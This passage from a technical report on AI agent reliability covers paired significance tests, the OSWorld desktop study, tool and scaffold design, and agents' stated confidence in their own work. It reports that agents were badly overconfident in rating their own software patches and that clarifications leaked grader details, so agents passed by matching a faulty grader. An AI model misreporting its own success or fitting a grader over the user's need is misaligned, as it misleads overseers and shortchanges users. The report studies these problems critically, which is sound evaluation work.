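| | Reliable after | Not reliable after |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable before | 90 | 10 |
| Not reliable before | 30 | 70 |

The 160 tasks that kept their status drop out. If the new instruction had no effect, the other 40 would be equally likely to move in either direction and should split roughly 20–20. With b tasks becoming reliable and c ceasing to be, the test statistic is

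χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10.

If the instruction had no effect, a value this large would occur only about 2 times in 1,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The same net gain can be much weaker evidence when more tasks change. If 90 tasks had become reliable and 70 had become unreliable, the net gain would still be 20, but χ² would be 2.5 and p about 0.11. When few tasks change, an exact version of the test treats each change as a coin toss. Even five improvements and no regressions give p = 0.06, so a comparison in which only five tasks change cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

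*The Regression Tax* (2026), a study of saved instructions for agents, uses the exact test and reports gains and regressions separately. It has only one run per task in each condition, which is enough to test the net effect, because chance flips are equally likely in both directions, but not to show which regressions are real.

McNemar's test ignores a task that goes from one success in three runs to two, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test counts such partial improvements. It takes the change in each task's number of successes, drops the zeros, ranks the rest by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the improvements. Suppose five tasks change by +1, +1, +1, +2 and −3. The three +1s tie for ranks 1 to 3, so each gets the average rank of 2, while the +2 gets rank 4 and the −3 gets rank 5. The improvements total 10 and the regressions 5. If the change had no effect, each total would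 be about 7.5. Five tasks are too few to conclude anything, but the same imbalance over a hundred changed tasks would be strong evidence.

Running several tests together requires a stricter significance threshold. *AgentRewind* (2026), on a method that lets agents recover from earlier mistakes, reports twelve Wilcoxon comparisons over 82 tasks. It applies the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on. Eleven of the twelve comparisons passed. The researchers excluded runs that ended in a transport error or a crash, which is fair only if the change doesn't affect how often runs fail in these ways.

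### A full case: desktop agents on OSWorld

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied why an agent that can do a desktop task once fails it the next time. Their GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of OSWorld's tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. They suspected randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions, and plans that differ from run to run, and tested each cause by changing it. They ran tasks three times per setting and applied both McNemar's test and the Wilcoxon test.

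To remove randomness from the model, they set the temperature to zero and used software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on how busy the server is. They did this with three small open models, since GPT-5 does not allow a temperature of zero. In a further test, the model also wrote a plan from the first screenshot and followed the same plan in every run. Each cell gives pass^1 and then pass^3:

| Model | Ordinary | Deterministic | Deterministic, fixed plan |
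|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% / 22.2% | 29.3% / 16.6% | 31.3% / 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% / 12.5% | 25.9% / 18.0% | 26.2% / 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% / 15.2% | 29.0% / 20.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |

Deterministic decoding increased the number of fully reliable tasks by a net 20 for OpenCUA and 19 for UI-TARS, but reduced it by a net 20 for Qwen. All three changes are statistically significant. Bjarnason and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the model. Setting the temperature to zero made one coding agent perform worse, while Devstral-2, running in the same scaffold, stayed at about 64%.

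Pass^3 was still 8 to 13 points lower than pass^1. The two would have been equal if both the model and the desktop had been deterministic, because every run of a task would have ended the same way. Something outside the model must have varied, probably the timing, since a screenshot taken slightly earlier may show a window that hasn't finished loading.

The fixed plan reversed most of Qwen's loss and added little to OpenCUA's gain. Its effect on UI-TARS is unclear because the published figures conflict. The paper reports a net gain of 14 fully reliable tasks out of 361, which would raise pass^3 by about 3.9 points, but it also reports that pass^3 rose by only 1.7 points.

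The remaining tests used stronger models. Each cell again gives pass^1 and then pass^3:

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Altered desktops | 56.1% / 41.6% | 67.5% / 55.7% | 51.6% / 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
| Retries without explanation | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 62.3% / 49.6% |
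| Retries with explanation | 73.0% / 63.2% | 77.4% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |
| Clarified, one round of plans | 71.0% / 61.8% | 71.3% / 63.2% | 56.7% / 43.5% |
| Clarified, two rounds of plans | 72.5% / 65.1% | 73.0% / 66.2% | 56.3% / 42.4% |

The team altered the desktops by changing the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone. Only Claude became significantly less reliable. The table understates the effect on Claude because one of the three runs in the altered setting was the original run on the ordinary desktop. For pass^1 to drop by 2.7 points overall, the other two runs must have been about 4 points worse on average.

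### Clearer instructions, or hints from the grader?

The team had GPT-5 compare each instruction with its grading script and add any requirement the instruction had left out. They then ran GPT-5 and Claude on the original and clarified versions, reviewed the tasks whose results changed most, and corrected 25 of the 361 tasks by hand. The clarifications had made 20 of these tasks impossible and five trivial. In one of the trivial tasks, the clarified instruction included the exact web address that the agent was supposed to find.

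Pass^3 rose by 12 points for GPT-5, 6 for Claude and 2.5 for Kimi. McNemar's test and the Wilcoxon test gave different results for Claude and Kimi. Claude gained a net 22 fully reliable tasks, which is significant on McNemar's test, but its average number of successes did not rise significantly on the Wilcoxon test. Kimi's net gain of 9 fully reliable tasks is not significant on McNemar's test, but the Wilcoxon test showed partial improvements.

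Some of these gains are probably real. One task originally asked the agent to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet. Success rose from 0% to 100% when the clarified version specified the file, the columns and which of his citation figures to use. A careful colleague might well have asked for some of those details.

Other gains came from matching a faulty grader. One user asked for the addresses of five self-service visa machines in Shenzhen, but a bug made the grader accept only three. The clarified instruction specified three, and the agent went from failing every run to passing every run, although a real user would have received two fewer addresses than they wanted. The paper does not separate these gains from those due to clearer instructions, so GPT-5's 12-point gain is not a clean estimate of how much ambiguity hurts performance.

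The manual corrections may also favor GPT-5 and Claude, because the team used those two models' runs to find the bad clarifications. The team did not use Kimi's runs for this, and Kimi gained the least, although its smaller gain could have other causes.

### Retries that depend on the verdict

In the retry tests, the benchmark graded each attempt, and an agent that failed could try again up to five times. In one version, the agent learned only that its attempt had failed. In the other, a model playing the user also explained the problem, using the benchmark's evaluation data.

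Comparing either version with an agent that gets no retries is a poor test of reliability. Only failed attempts were retried, so retries could raise the success rate but not lower it. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt. Without retries, it would succeed on three runs in a row about 3% of the time. With up to five independent retries per run, it would succeed on a single run 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶) and on three in a row 69% of the time, even though the agent itself would be no better. The actual gains were much smaller, presumably because the agent tended to repeat its mistakes.

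Comparing the two kinds of retry is more useful, because both used the verdict and allowed the same number of attempts. Explanations raised pass^3 by a further 7.5 points for GPT-5, 3.8 for Claude and 13.8 for Kimi, so the agents clearly benefited from what they learned, not only from having another chance.

Some of the simulated user's explanations resolved a real ambiguity. When asked to add a "note" to a slide, Kimi added a comment, and the simulated user explained that it wanted speaker notes. Other explanations revealed what the grader was checking. When asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", Claude turned off the setting for dimming, but the grader was checking the setting for how long the computer waits before it counts as idle. Claude passed after the simulated user gave it the exact name and value of that setting. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues present this as an ambiguity,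 but Claude's first attempt seems closer to what the user asked for.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also conclude that clarifying the instructions once can match or beat plain retries. That is true of GPT-5 and roughly true of Claude, but Kimi did much better with plain retries.

### Plans from earlier runs

To test the third suspected cause, the team ran the clarified tasks, told a model which runs had passed, and had it write advice and a plan for the next set of runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen by 7.5 points and Kimi's by 4.2, while Claude's had fallen slightly. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that variation in plans is a key cause of unreliability. The evidence is indirect, because the new plans may simply have been better. The fixed plans in the earlier test, which didn't use information from previous runs, also reduced variation but brought little consistent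 benefit. The agent was also repeating the same tasks, so these gains don't show that the advice would help with new ones.

The paper makes 24 comparisons with two tests each, all judged at p < 0.05, so chance alone would produce about two significant results even if none of the changes had any effect. The largest effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. For example, Kimi's net gain of 100 fully reliable tasks from explained retries gives a χ² of at least 28, however many tasks regressed. A result like Claude's net loss of 15 tasks after one round of plans is much less certain.

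### What would carry over to use without a grader

A company could use the clarification result by writing down what it will accept before the agent starts, such as the file name, the format and where to save the result. These details should come from what its users need, not from a benchmark's script. Agents could also ask about an ambiguous word like "note" before acting, which seems promising but wasn't tested. In these experiments, the agents received the clarifications without asking, so we don't know whether they would have noticed the ambiguity themselves.

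Explanations after a failure would help in ordinary use only when someone notices the failure. A person who opens the slide will see a comment in the wrong place, but may not notice a wrong citation count in a spreadsheet. An ordinary user's feedback would therefore probably add less than the 4 to 14 points that these explanations added.

Automatic retries would not carry over to deployment unless the company has its own check that can tell success from failure. The plans from earlier runs would not carry over either, because they relied on correct labels for every run. In a fairer experiment, someone who knows what the user wants but has not seen the grading script would write the clarifications. The agent would get the "try again" message after successes as well as failures, to measure how many good results it then spoils.

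### Checklist for a paper that reports a reliability gain

- Look for pass^k or per-task results from repeated runs. A higher average success rate alone doesn't show better consistency.
- Add up every attempt and token, including failed attempts, checking steps and the runs that produced the advice or training data.
- Find out what starts a retry and what ends it. If the grader's verdict does either, compare the result with the baseline's pass@k for the same number of attempts.
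- Check who wrote the new prompts, hints or memories, and whether they had seen the grading script or the test tasks.
- For a method that interrupts the agent, look for a comparison with a neutral interruption.
- Look for a rerun of the unchanged agent from the same period, on all the tasks and not only those it had failed.
- Look for separate counts of tasks gained and tasks lost, and a test that pairs results by task.
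- Count the comparisons. One barely significant result among twenty is weak evidence.
- Read a few of the tasks that improved, and ask whether a real user would prefer the new result.

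## Designing tools and interfaces that prevent errors

Developers can prevent some of an agent's mistakes by changing the software between the model and the task, which usually costs far less than training a model. This software determines which actions the agent can take, how the model writes their arguments, what output the model gets back, and which actions it blocks. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) calls it the agent-computer interface and argues that models need different interfaces from people. A programmer can skim past forty irrelevant search results, for example, but a model has to process every one, and the clutter can make its next step worse.

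### Better tools for the airline

Better tools could prevent several of the errors in the earlier flight-change example. A single rebooking tool that either cancels the old flight and books the new one, or does neither, would keep a timeout from leaving the passenger without a seat. It would also give the model one call to get right instead of two.

The booking tool could check the number of bags to charge for against the passenger's cabin and membership tier, and reject a wrong number. Better still, it could calculate the number itself and drop the argument, so the model can't enter a wrong one.

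When a tool rejects a call, the error message should help the model fix it. If the model names a payment method that isn't on file, a list of the methods on file lets it correct the call at the next step, while "invalid request" doesn't identify the problem. Empty replies can also be confusing, so when a command prints nothing, SWE-agent returns "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output".

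Tools can also return too much output. SWE-agent's search shows matches only if there are 50 or fewer. Otherwise, it suggests a narrower search. Its file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below.

Some actions are worth blocking outright. SWE-agent passes each edit through a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes. If the edit would break the code's syntax, the scaffold discards it, shows the model the error and the surrounding lines, and prompts it to try again. This keeps the model from building on a broken file. The airline's flight-change tool could likewise reject changes to basic economy fares, so the model wouldn't have to remember the policy.

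### SWE-agent, one part at a time

Yang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their interface one at a time to find out which ones mattered. With the full interface, an agent using GPT-4 Turbo completed 18.0% of the 300 software repairs in SWE-bench Lite.

| Part of the interface | SWE-agent's version | Success rate with alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Replaces a range of lines and blocks broken code | 15.0% without the block; 10.3% with no edit command |
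| Search | Gives a short list of matches | 12.0% showing one match at a time; 15.7% with no search command |
| File viewer | Shows 100 lines | 14.3% with 30 lines; 12.7% with the whole file |
| History | Keeps the last five tool results in full | 15.0% keeping all of them |

Showing search matches one at a time was worse than having no search command. Many text editors work this way, and it suits people, who stop when they find what they need, but the agent tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or space.

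The paper's headline figure is SWE-agent's gain of 10.7 percentage points over an agent with only a Linux command line. That comparison favors SWE-agent, because only its prompt included a worked example. When both agents had the example, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of tasks and the command-line agent solved 11.0%, a gap of 7 points. When neither had it, they solved 16.3% and 7.3%, a gap of 9 points.

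The largest differences in the table are probably real, but a 3-point drop is only nine tasks, and two runs of the same agent could differ by that much. Yang and colleagues designed the interface on separate development tasks, so they were not fitting it to the test tasks. The experiments measure only the average success rate, so they don't show whether a better interface makes an agent more consistent.

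Stronger models have since made much of this design work unnecessary for coding. The SWE-agent team also built *mini-SWE-agent*, whose only tool is a command line, and writes in its documentation that a lot of the special tooling it emphasized in 2024 is no longer needed. The SWE-bench team now uses this simple scaffold to compare models on equal terms. In Liu and Han's comparison, mini-SWE-agent performed about as well as Claude Code on average.

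Coding may be an unusually favorable case, though. Models' training data contain huge numbers of command-line sessions, and compilers and test suites already return informative errors. An airline's private booking system has neither advantage.

### Charging the customer twice

Some errors arise because the agent lacks information that only the tool's owner has. For example:

1. The agent calls a payment tool to charge a passenger $120.
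2. The payment company charges her card, but its reply gets lost on the way back.
3. After 30 seconds, the scaffold reports a timeout to the model.
4. The model assumes that the payment failed and calls the tool again.
5. The second call works, and the passenger has now paid $240.

The retry would have been correct if the tool were atomic, meaning that each call either takes full effect and reports success, or has no effect and reports failure. Many real services are not atomic. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes three problems besides the late timeout. A new record may take a while to appear, so an agent that looks for it immediately won't find it. A call may do only part of its job, such as creating an invoice without an amount. Another program may change a record after the agent reads it but before the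 agent writes to it.

Engineers have long dealt with lost replies by using idempotency keys. The scaffold gives each intended action a unique key and sends the same key with every attempt. The payment service stores the keys it has processed. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original result without charging the card again.

In Mansoor and colleagues' design, the scaffold calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its arguments and the current time window. If the model rewords a message before resending it, or the retry falls into the next window, the key changes and the service treats the retry as a new action. If a customer deliberately buys the same thing twice within one window, the second purchase gets the same key and doesn't go through. It would be safer to generate a random key when the agent first decides on the action and reuse it for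 every retry.

Many services don't accept identity keys. With those that don't, the scaffold can read the state back before retrying, for example by listing the recent charges on the reservation. It needs a postcondition, a precise test of whether the action had its full intended effect. "A booking exists" is too weak, because the booking might lack a seat or a payment. "One booking exists, with a confirmed seat and a single charge of $120" would catch both problems, as well as a double charge.

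Mansoor and colleagues put these ideas into a wrapper around each tool. After an unclear result, the wrapper waits and checks the postcondition. If the postcondition holds, the wrapper reports success to the model, and if not, it calls the tool again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again, and reports failure if it runs out of attempts.

They tested the wrapper in a simulation with a small Gemini model, on two tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the high fault level, each call had a 35% chance of timing out, plus smaller chances of the other three faults. Each figure in the table below comes from 25 runs, and each cell lists the blindly retrying agent first and the wrapped agent second.

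| Task | Faults | Success rate | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate account | Low | 92% / 100% | 20% / 0% |
| Activate account | Medium | 84% / 100% | 44% / 16% |
| Activate account | High | 64% / 100% | 72% / 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% / 100% | 32% / 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% / 96% | 52% / 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 96% / 100% | 76% / 20% |

The wrapper barely changed the success rate for invoices, which was already close to 100%. But the unwrapped agent repeated an action in three-quarters of its high-fault invoice runs, a problem that success rates alone don't show.

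The success rates for account activation also include runs with duplicated actions. The task requires exactly one welcome message, but the published success condition checks only the account's status and activation date. At the high fault level, the unwrapped agent succeeded in 64% of runs and duplicated an action in 72%, so at least 36% of its runs did both. The wrapped agent's 100% success rate likewise includes the 20% of runs in which it duplicated an action.

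The comparison also exaggerates the benefit over an ordinary agent. The unwrapped agent was instructed to retry failed calls without checking and not to use identity keys. A capable model might check the account unprompted. The experiment is good evidence that blind retries are harmful, but weaker evidence that most agents need this wrapper.

Checking seems to matter more than retrying. In a separate test on the activation task, the agent succeeded in about 58% of runs when it retried blindly, 72% with the full wrapper, and 80% with a version that checked but never retried. The last two results are too close to rank, but every retry is another chance to repeat an action. Some duplicates remained with the full wrapper, which also suggests that the keys didn't catch every repeated call, since a working key makes a repeat harmless.

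### Rules for known failures

A scaffold can also intervene when an agent is about to repeat a mistake earlier agents made. Agarwal and Jain built FIRE, a set of rules for doing this, by studying failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In one common failure, an agent writes a working server, tests it and finishes. The server shuts down along with the agent's command-line session, so the grader finds nothing running.

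The rule for this failure has three parts:

- It applies only if the task description asks for a server or similar program that stays available.
- It triggers when the agent tries to finish after launching the server, unless the agent has detached it from the session and tested it in a later command.
- It then adds an instruction to restart the server in a new session and test it separately.

The rule doesn't help the agent write the server. Other rules block actions instead of giving advice. For example, when the task is to recover a damaged database, one rule blocks any command that could alter the database until the agent has made a full copy.

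To test whether the rules' content mattered, Agarwal and Jain ran five versions of an agent in random order. All five used Terra, the middle of three GPT-5.6 models, and each version attempted 14 tasks covered by the rules, twice per task. One version received a general request to review its work whenever a rule would have triggered. Two others received a general instruction on every task, one to verify the result and the other to reconsider the solution.

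| Version | Successful runs | Runs with the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11 of 28 | 11 of 24 |
| FIRE's rules | 17 of 28 | 22 of 24 |
| General message at the same moments | 10 of 28 | 13 of 24 |
| Always verify | 11 of 28 | 14 of 24 |
| Always reconsider | 12 of 28 | 12 of 24 |

The general message controls for the effect of interrupting the agent, so the 25-point difference between it and the rules reflects the specific advice. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 46 points, and the main significance test gives p = 0.061. There is stronger evidence that the rules changed behavior, since agents with the rules took the intended precaution in almost every run, while the others took it only about half the time.

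Only 12 of the 22 runs that included the precaution passed. In one task, the agent had to write a replacement for a compiled program. Because of the rule, it compared its version with the original in both runs, but both versions were still wrong.

Agarwal and Jain also ran 87 of the benchmark's tasks twice with and without rules, using a different set of rules for each model. Luna is the weakest model and Sol the strongest.

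| Model | Success rate | pass^2 | Tasks where a rule triggered | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 59.8% → 63.2% | 50.6% → 54.0% | 12 | −5% |
| Terra | 64.4% → 70.7% | 55.2% → 60.9% | 15 | +1% |
| Sol | 75.3% → 80.5% | 64.4% → 73.6% | 81 | +48% |

None of the three gains in success rate is statistically significant. Terra's results are still consistent with the rules working, because it had 11 more successful runs with the rules, and 10 of those came from the 14 tasks the rules cover.

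Sol had the largest gain in pass^2, but the share of tasks it solved at least once barely rose, from 86.2% to 87.4%. This suggests that the rules made it more consistent on tasks it could already do. But Sol's rules were so broad that they triggered on almost every task and raised costs by nearly half, and the experiment with general messages didn't include Sol. Some of its gain may therefore come from the extra work rather than the advice.

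Agarwal and Jain wrote the rules after studying failures on this benchmark, so these results don't show that the rules would help with new tasks. They also co-founded the company that develops the software for running such rules, so an independent test would be especially valuable.

### How much does the whole scaffold matter?

Companies usually choose a complete scaffold rather than individual features. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in five scaffolds, with 84,600 runs in total. Its 100 everyday tasks included choosing a restaurant using a folder of messy, contradictory files.

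The best and worst scaffolds were 8.3 points apart for a typical model, while the best and worst models were 47.9 points apart for a typical scaffold. Among the five highest-scoring models, the gap between scaffolds was 9.6 points and the gap between models was 7.9. Selecting the five best models is bound to narrow the gap between them, so this doesn't show that scaffolds matter more in general. But the comparison is relevant to a company that has already decided to use a leading model.

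Chance explains only a small part of the gap between scaffolds. Repeating the tasks typically changed a score by about 2 points, so the best and worst of five identical scaffolds would have differed by only 2 or 3 points. Liu and Han typically found that the choice of scaffold had no effect beyond chance on hard coding tasks, so it may matter more for everyday office work than for coding.

The table gives the success rate and then pass^3 for four of the models:

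| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% / 52.7% | 64.7% / 51.3% | 62.4% / 47.7% | 55.4% / 37.7% | 64.7% / 54.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% / 48.3% | 65.3% / 53.0% | 60.0% / 45.0% | 63.0% / 44.7% | 60.0% / 44.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% / 41.7% | 61.1% / 49.7% | 60.0% / 48.3% | 54.1% / 33.3% | 63.7% / 51.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0% / 35.7% | 44.6% / 25.0% | 48.7% / 24.3% | 38.1% / 13.7% | 49.4% / 31.3% |

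Two scaffolds with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. Across the 18 models that ran in all five scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex had average success rates of 42.4% and 42.2%, but average pass^3 of 24.0% and 27.4%. With Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Code had a higher success rate than Pi but a lower pass^3. A company that needs its agent to work every time might therefore choose a different scaffold than a company that looks only at the average success rate.

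The best scaffold also depended on the model. Claude Code was the worst choice for five of the six highest-scoring models but the best for seven of the ten lowest-scoring ones.

Some of these gaps seem to come from runs that delivered nothing usable. Gemini 4 Carbon failed every requirement in 13.7% of its runs in Pi and 13.1% in Claude Code, but in no more than 1.3% in any other scaffold. Without those runs, its success rate would have been about 63% in Pi and 62% in Claude Code, similar to its rates elsewhere. The data don't show whether the agent, the scaffold or the network caused these failures. If the cause is a simple technical fault, fixing it could help Gemini more than any redesign of the tools.

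ShellBench's strict grading also affects the scores. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because the answer didn't name all the files that supported the choice. The user had asked for those files, so the failures are legitimate, but differences in scores between scaffolds could partly reflect how completely agents report their sources. The OpenClaw Foundation, where Koc works, develops one of the five scaffolds. That scaffold came third on average, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

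The gaps can be much larger for other models and tasks. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four models in each of four scaffolds on several benchmarks, running each task four times. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning with very long inputs, MiniMax M3 succeeded in 87.0% of runs in Codex and 12.7% in Pi. On a sample of 45 SWE-bench repairs, the same model did worst in Codex (30.6%) and best in OpenCode (62.8%). A scaffold's average rank is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work with a particular model on a particular task.

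The share of runs that finish without errors is also a poor guide to how well an agent performs. On ClawMark, a benchmark of work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 out of 100 in OpenCode but about 12 in both Pi and Codex, although over 99% of its runs in those two ended normally. In 40.5% of the Pi runs, the model described its next action in its reasoning but then output neither a tool call nor a message. This does not seem to be the main cause of the low score, because the Pi runs without this problem scored almost as badly.

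### The work behind each fix

Most of these fixes need separate work for each tool or type of failure. Mansoor and colleagues had to write a postcondition for each task, because a tool call alone doesn't show everything the action is meant to do. The check also depends on accurate data. If the booking system shows an out-of-date record, the wrapper may repeat an action that has already worked.

FIRE shows how much adjustment a rule may need. Agarwal and Jain tested 13 configurations for Terra before choosing the final one. An early version of the server rule triggered in 82 of 178 runs because it treated every Python or Node script as a server. Another rule, meant for tasks that require exact text replacements, triggered on a chess task because the description asked for one answer per line. Agarwal and Jain dropped several broad rules, including general advice to verify more thoroughly, after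 they had no effect or made results worse. They didn't record how many hours this tuning took.

Rules based on past failures may also fit only those failures, as the rewritten scaffolds that Wang and colleagues tested largely did. The server rule has a better chance than most of carrying over, because any server can shut down with the session that started it. It also helped the other two GPT-5.6 models in a small test, raising Sol's successes from 7 to 19 of 21 runs and Luna's from 11 to 19. But the rule targeted five of the seven tasks in that test.

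Better models will probably keep reducing the value of tools that make up for clumsy editing or searching, but agents will still need identity keys and ways to read the state back. After a timeout, even an agent that reasons perfectly can't know whether a payment went through unless a tool lets it check. A developer with limited time should therefore start with actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, messages and deletions.

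## Asking an agent whether it has succeeded

Better tools can't catch every mistake, so operators still have to decide which finished jobs to trust. An easy way to decide is to ask the agent how likely it is to have succeeded. The airline could let a rebooking go through if the agent gives it at least a 90% chance of being right, and send the rest to staff. Operators can also ask before a run, to choose which tasks to give the agent, or during it, to stop runs that are going badly.

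### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs. Here are two ways it could rate them:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every run | Perfect | 0.5, the same as chance |
| 95% for runs that succeed, 85% for runs that fail | Overstates the success rate by 58 points | 1.0, perfect |

A constant rating of 30% is enough to predict how many of the next 100 runs will fail, and therefore how many staff the airline needs to fix them, but it doesn't help an operator choose which runs to check. With ratings of 95% and 85%, an operator can catch every failure by checking each run rated below 90%, even though the ratings are useless as probabilities.

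Some decisions need both calibration and discrimination. If checking a booking costs $5 and a wrong booking costs $100, the airline should check any booking with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. That rule works only if the stated chances are accurate and differ between good and bad bookings.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than an inability to distinguish success from failure. An operator with enough graded runs can look up how often the agent succeeded when it stated 85% confidence, and use that figure instead. This kind of correction can't help if the agent gives the same ratings to its successes and its failures.

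### A hundred software repairs

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each model attempted the repairs, and fresh copies of the same model then estimated the chance of success. The copies could read the code but not run it. They made their estimates in four situations:

- before the run, from the task and the existing code
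- a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, from the agent's work so far
- after the run, from the finished patch
- after the run, with an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate

| Model | Actual success rate | Stated before | Stated after | Stated after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
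| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their ratings did little to separate good patches from bad ones. The next table gives discrimination, with the 95% confidence intervals that the paper reports:

| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
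| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Only one of these intervals lies entirely above 0.5. With as few as 22 successes per model, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell good patches from bad.

Kaddour and colleagues found that all three models discriminated slightly better before the run than in an ordinary review afterward, although they had less information. They suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model gave itself a 45% chance of adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, because it would have to know the exact name of an internal option. After reading the patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The explanation is reasonable, but the differences in discrimination are well within the margin of error. The three models also worked on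 the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked on different tasks.

Estimates made during the run would be the most useful for saving money. Between the first and last checkpoints, average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. However, it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a fall was not a useful warning. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so stopping the runs with the steepest falls would, if anything, have stopped the wrong ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its discrimination rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

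### Which patches to accept

Suppose a company has 100 patches, 70 of them wrong, and accepts every patch rated 0.7 or above. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, 72% of the wrong patches scored that high in an ordinary review and 45% in a bug-hunting review. The company would therefore accept about 50 wrong patches with ordinary review and about 32 with bug-hunting review.

That looks like a large improvement, but the two percentages cover only the wrong patches. Whether the reviewer's judgment has improved depends on what happens to the 30 correct ones. Assume that an ordinary review can't tell the two apart and so accepts 72% of the correct patches too. Bug-hunting could then have either of these effects:

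| | Ordinary review | Bug-hunting lowers all ratings | Bug-hunting lowers only wrong patches' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches accepted | 50 | 32 | 32 |
| Correct patches accepted | 22 | 14 | 22 |
| Share of accepted patches that are correct | 30% | 30% | 41% |

If all ratings fall together, the company accepts fewer patches, but the accepted patches are no better on average. It could get the same result by raising its acceptance threshold, without paying for the longer review, which cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

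Bug-hunting lowered GPT's ratings almost equally on wrong patches (12 points) and correct ones (11 points). Recalibrating its ordinary ratings brought the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success) down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. But ratings that distinguish so poorly between correct and wrong patches can still be well calibrated if they all sit near 35%, so the low error doesn't show that GPT can tell them apart. Bug-hunting may have improved the other two models' judgment. Gemini's ratings fell by 18 points on wrong patches and 5 on correct ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

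Bug-hunting does sometimes find the actual fault. One failed patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. In an ordinary review, the agent put the chance that the patch was correct at 85%. When asked to look for bugs, it found that a later function would still drop the field, and put the chance at 25%.

Agents seem to find it much harder to notice a fault than to fix it. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected defects that human programmers had introduced while making another change. Five models fixed the defect 91% of the time on average when told about it, but when given only the original task, they completed it without the defect 20% of the time.

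### Asking a different model

A model might rate a patch too highly because it recognizes its own style. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks:

| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

The paper concludes that GPT is biased toward its own work and Gemini against its own. A simpler explanation is that both reviewers thought GPT's patches were better, by about 20 points. The reviewers may have been right, since GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks. Measuring self-preference properly would require comparing ratings of equally good patches.

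Either way, switching reviewers did not solve the problem. Every pairing was overconfident, and discrimination ranged from 0.39 to 0.57.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. Before the runs, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. After bug-hunting, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions about financial documents, although the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.21 under a provisional regrading.

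*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the verdicts of proprietary models released after 2025 match their stated confidence better than those of earlier models. Newer models may therefore be more consistent judges, but their verdicts about the work can still be wrong.

### Why search and code affect confidence differently

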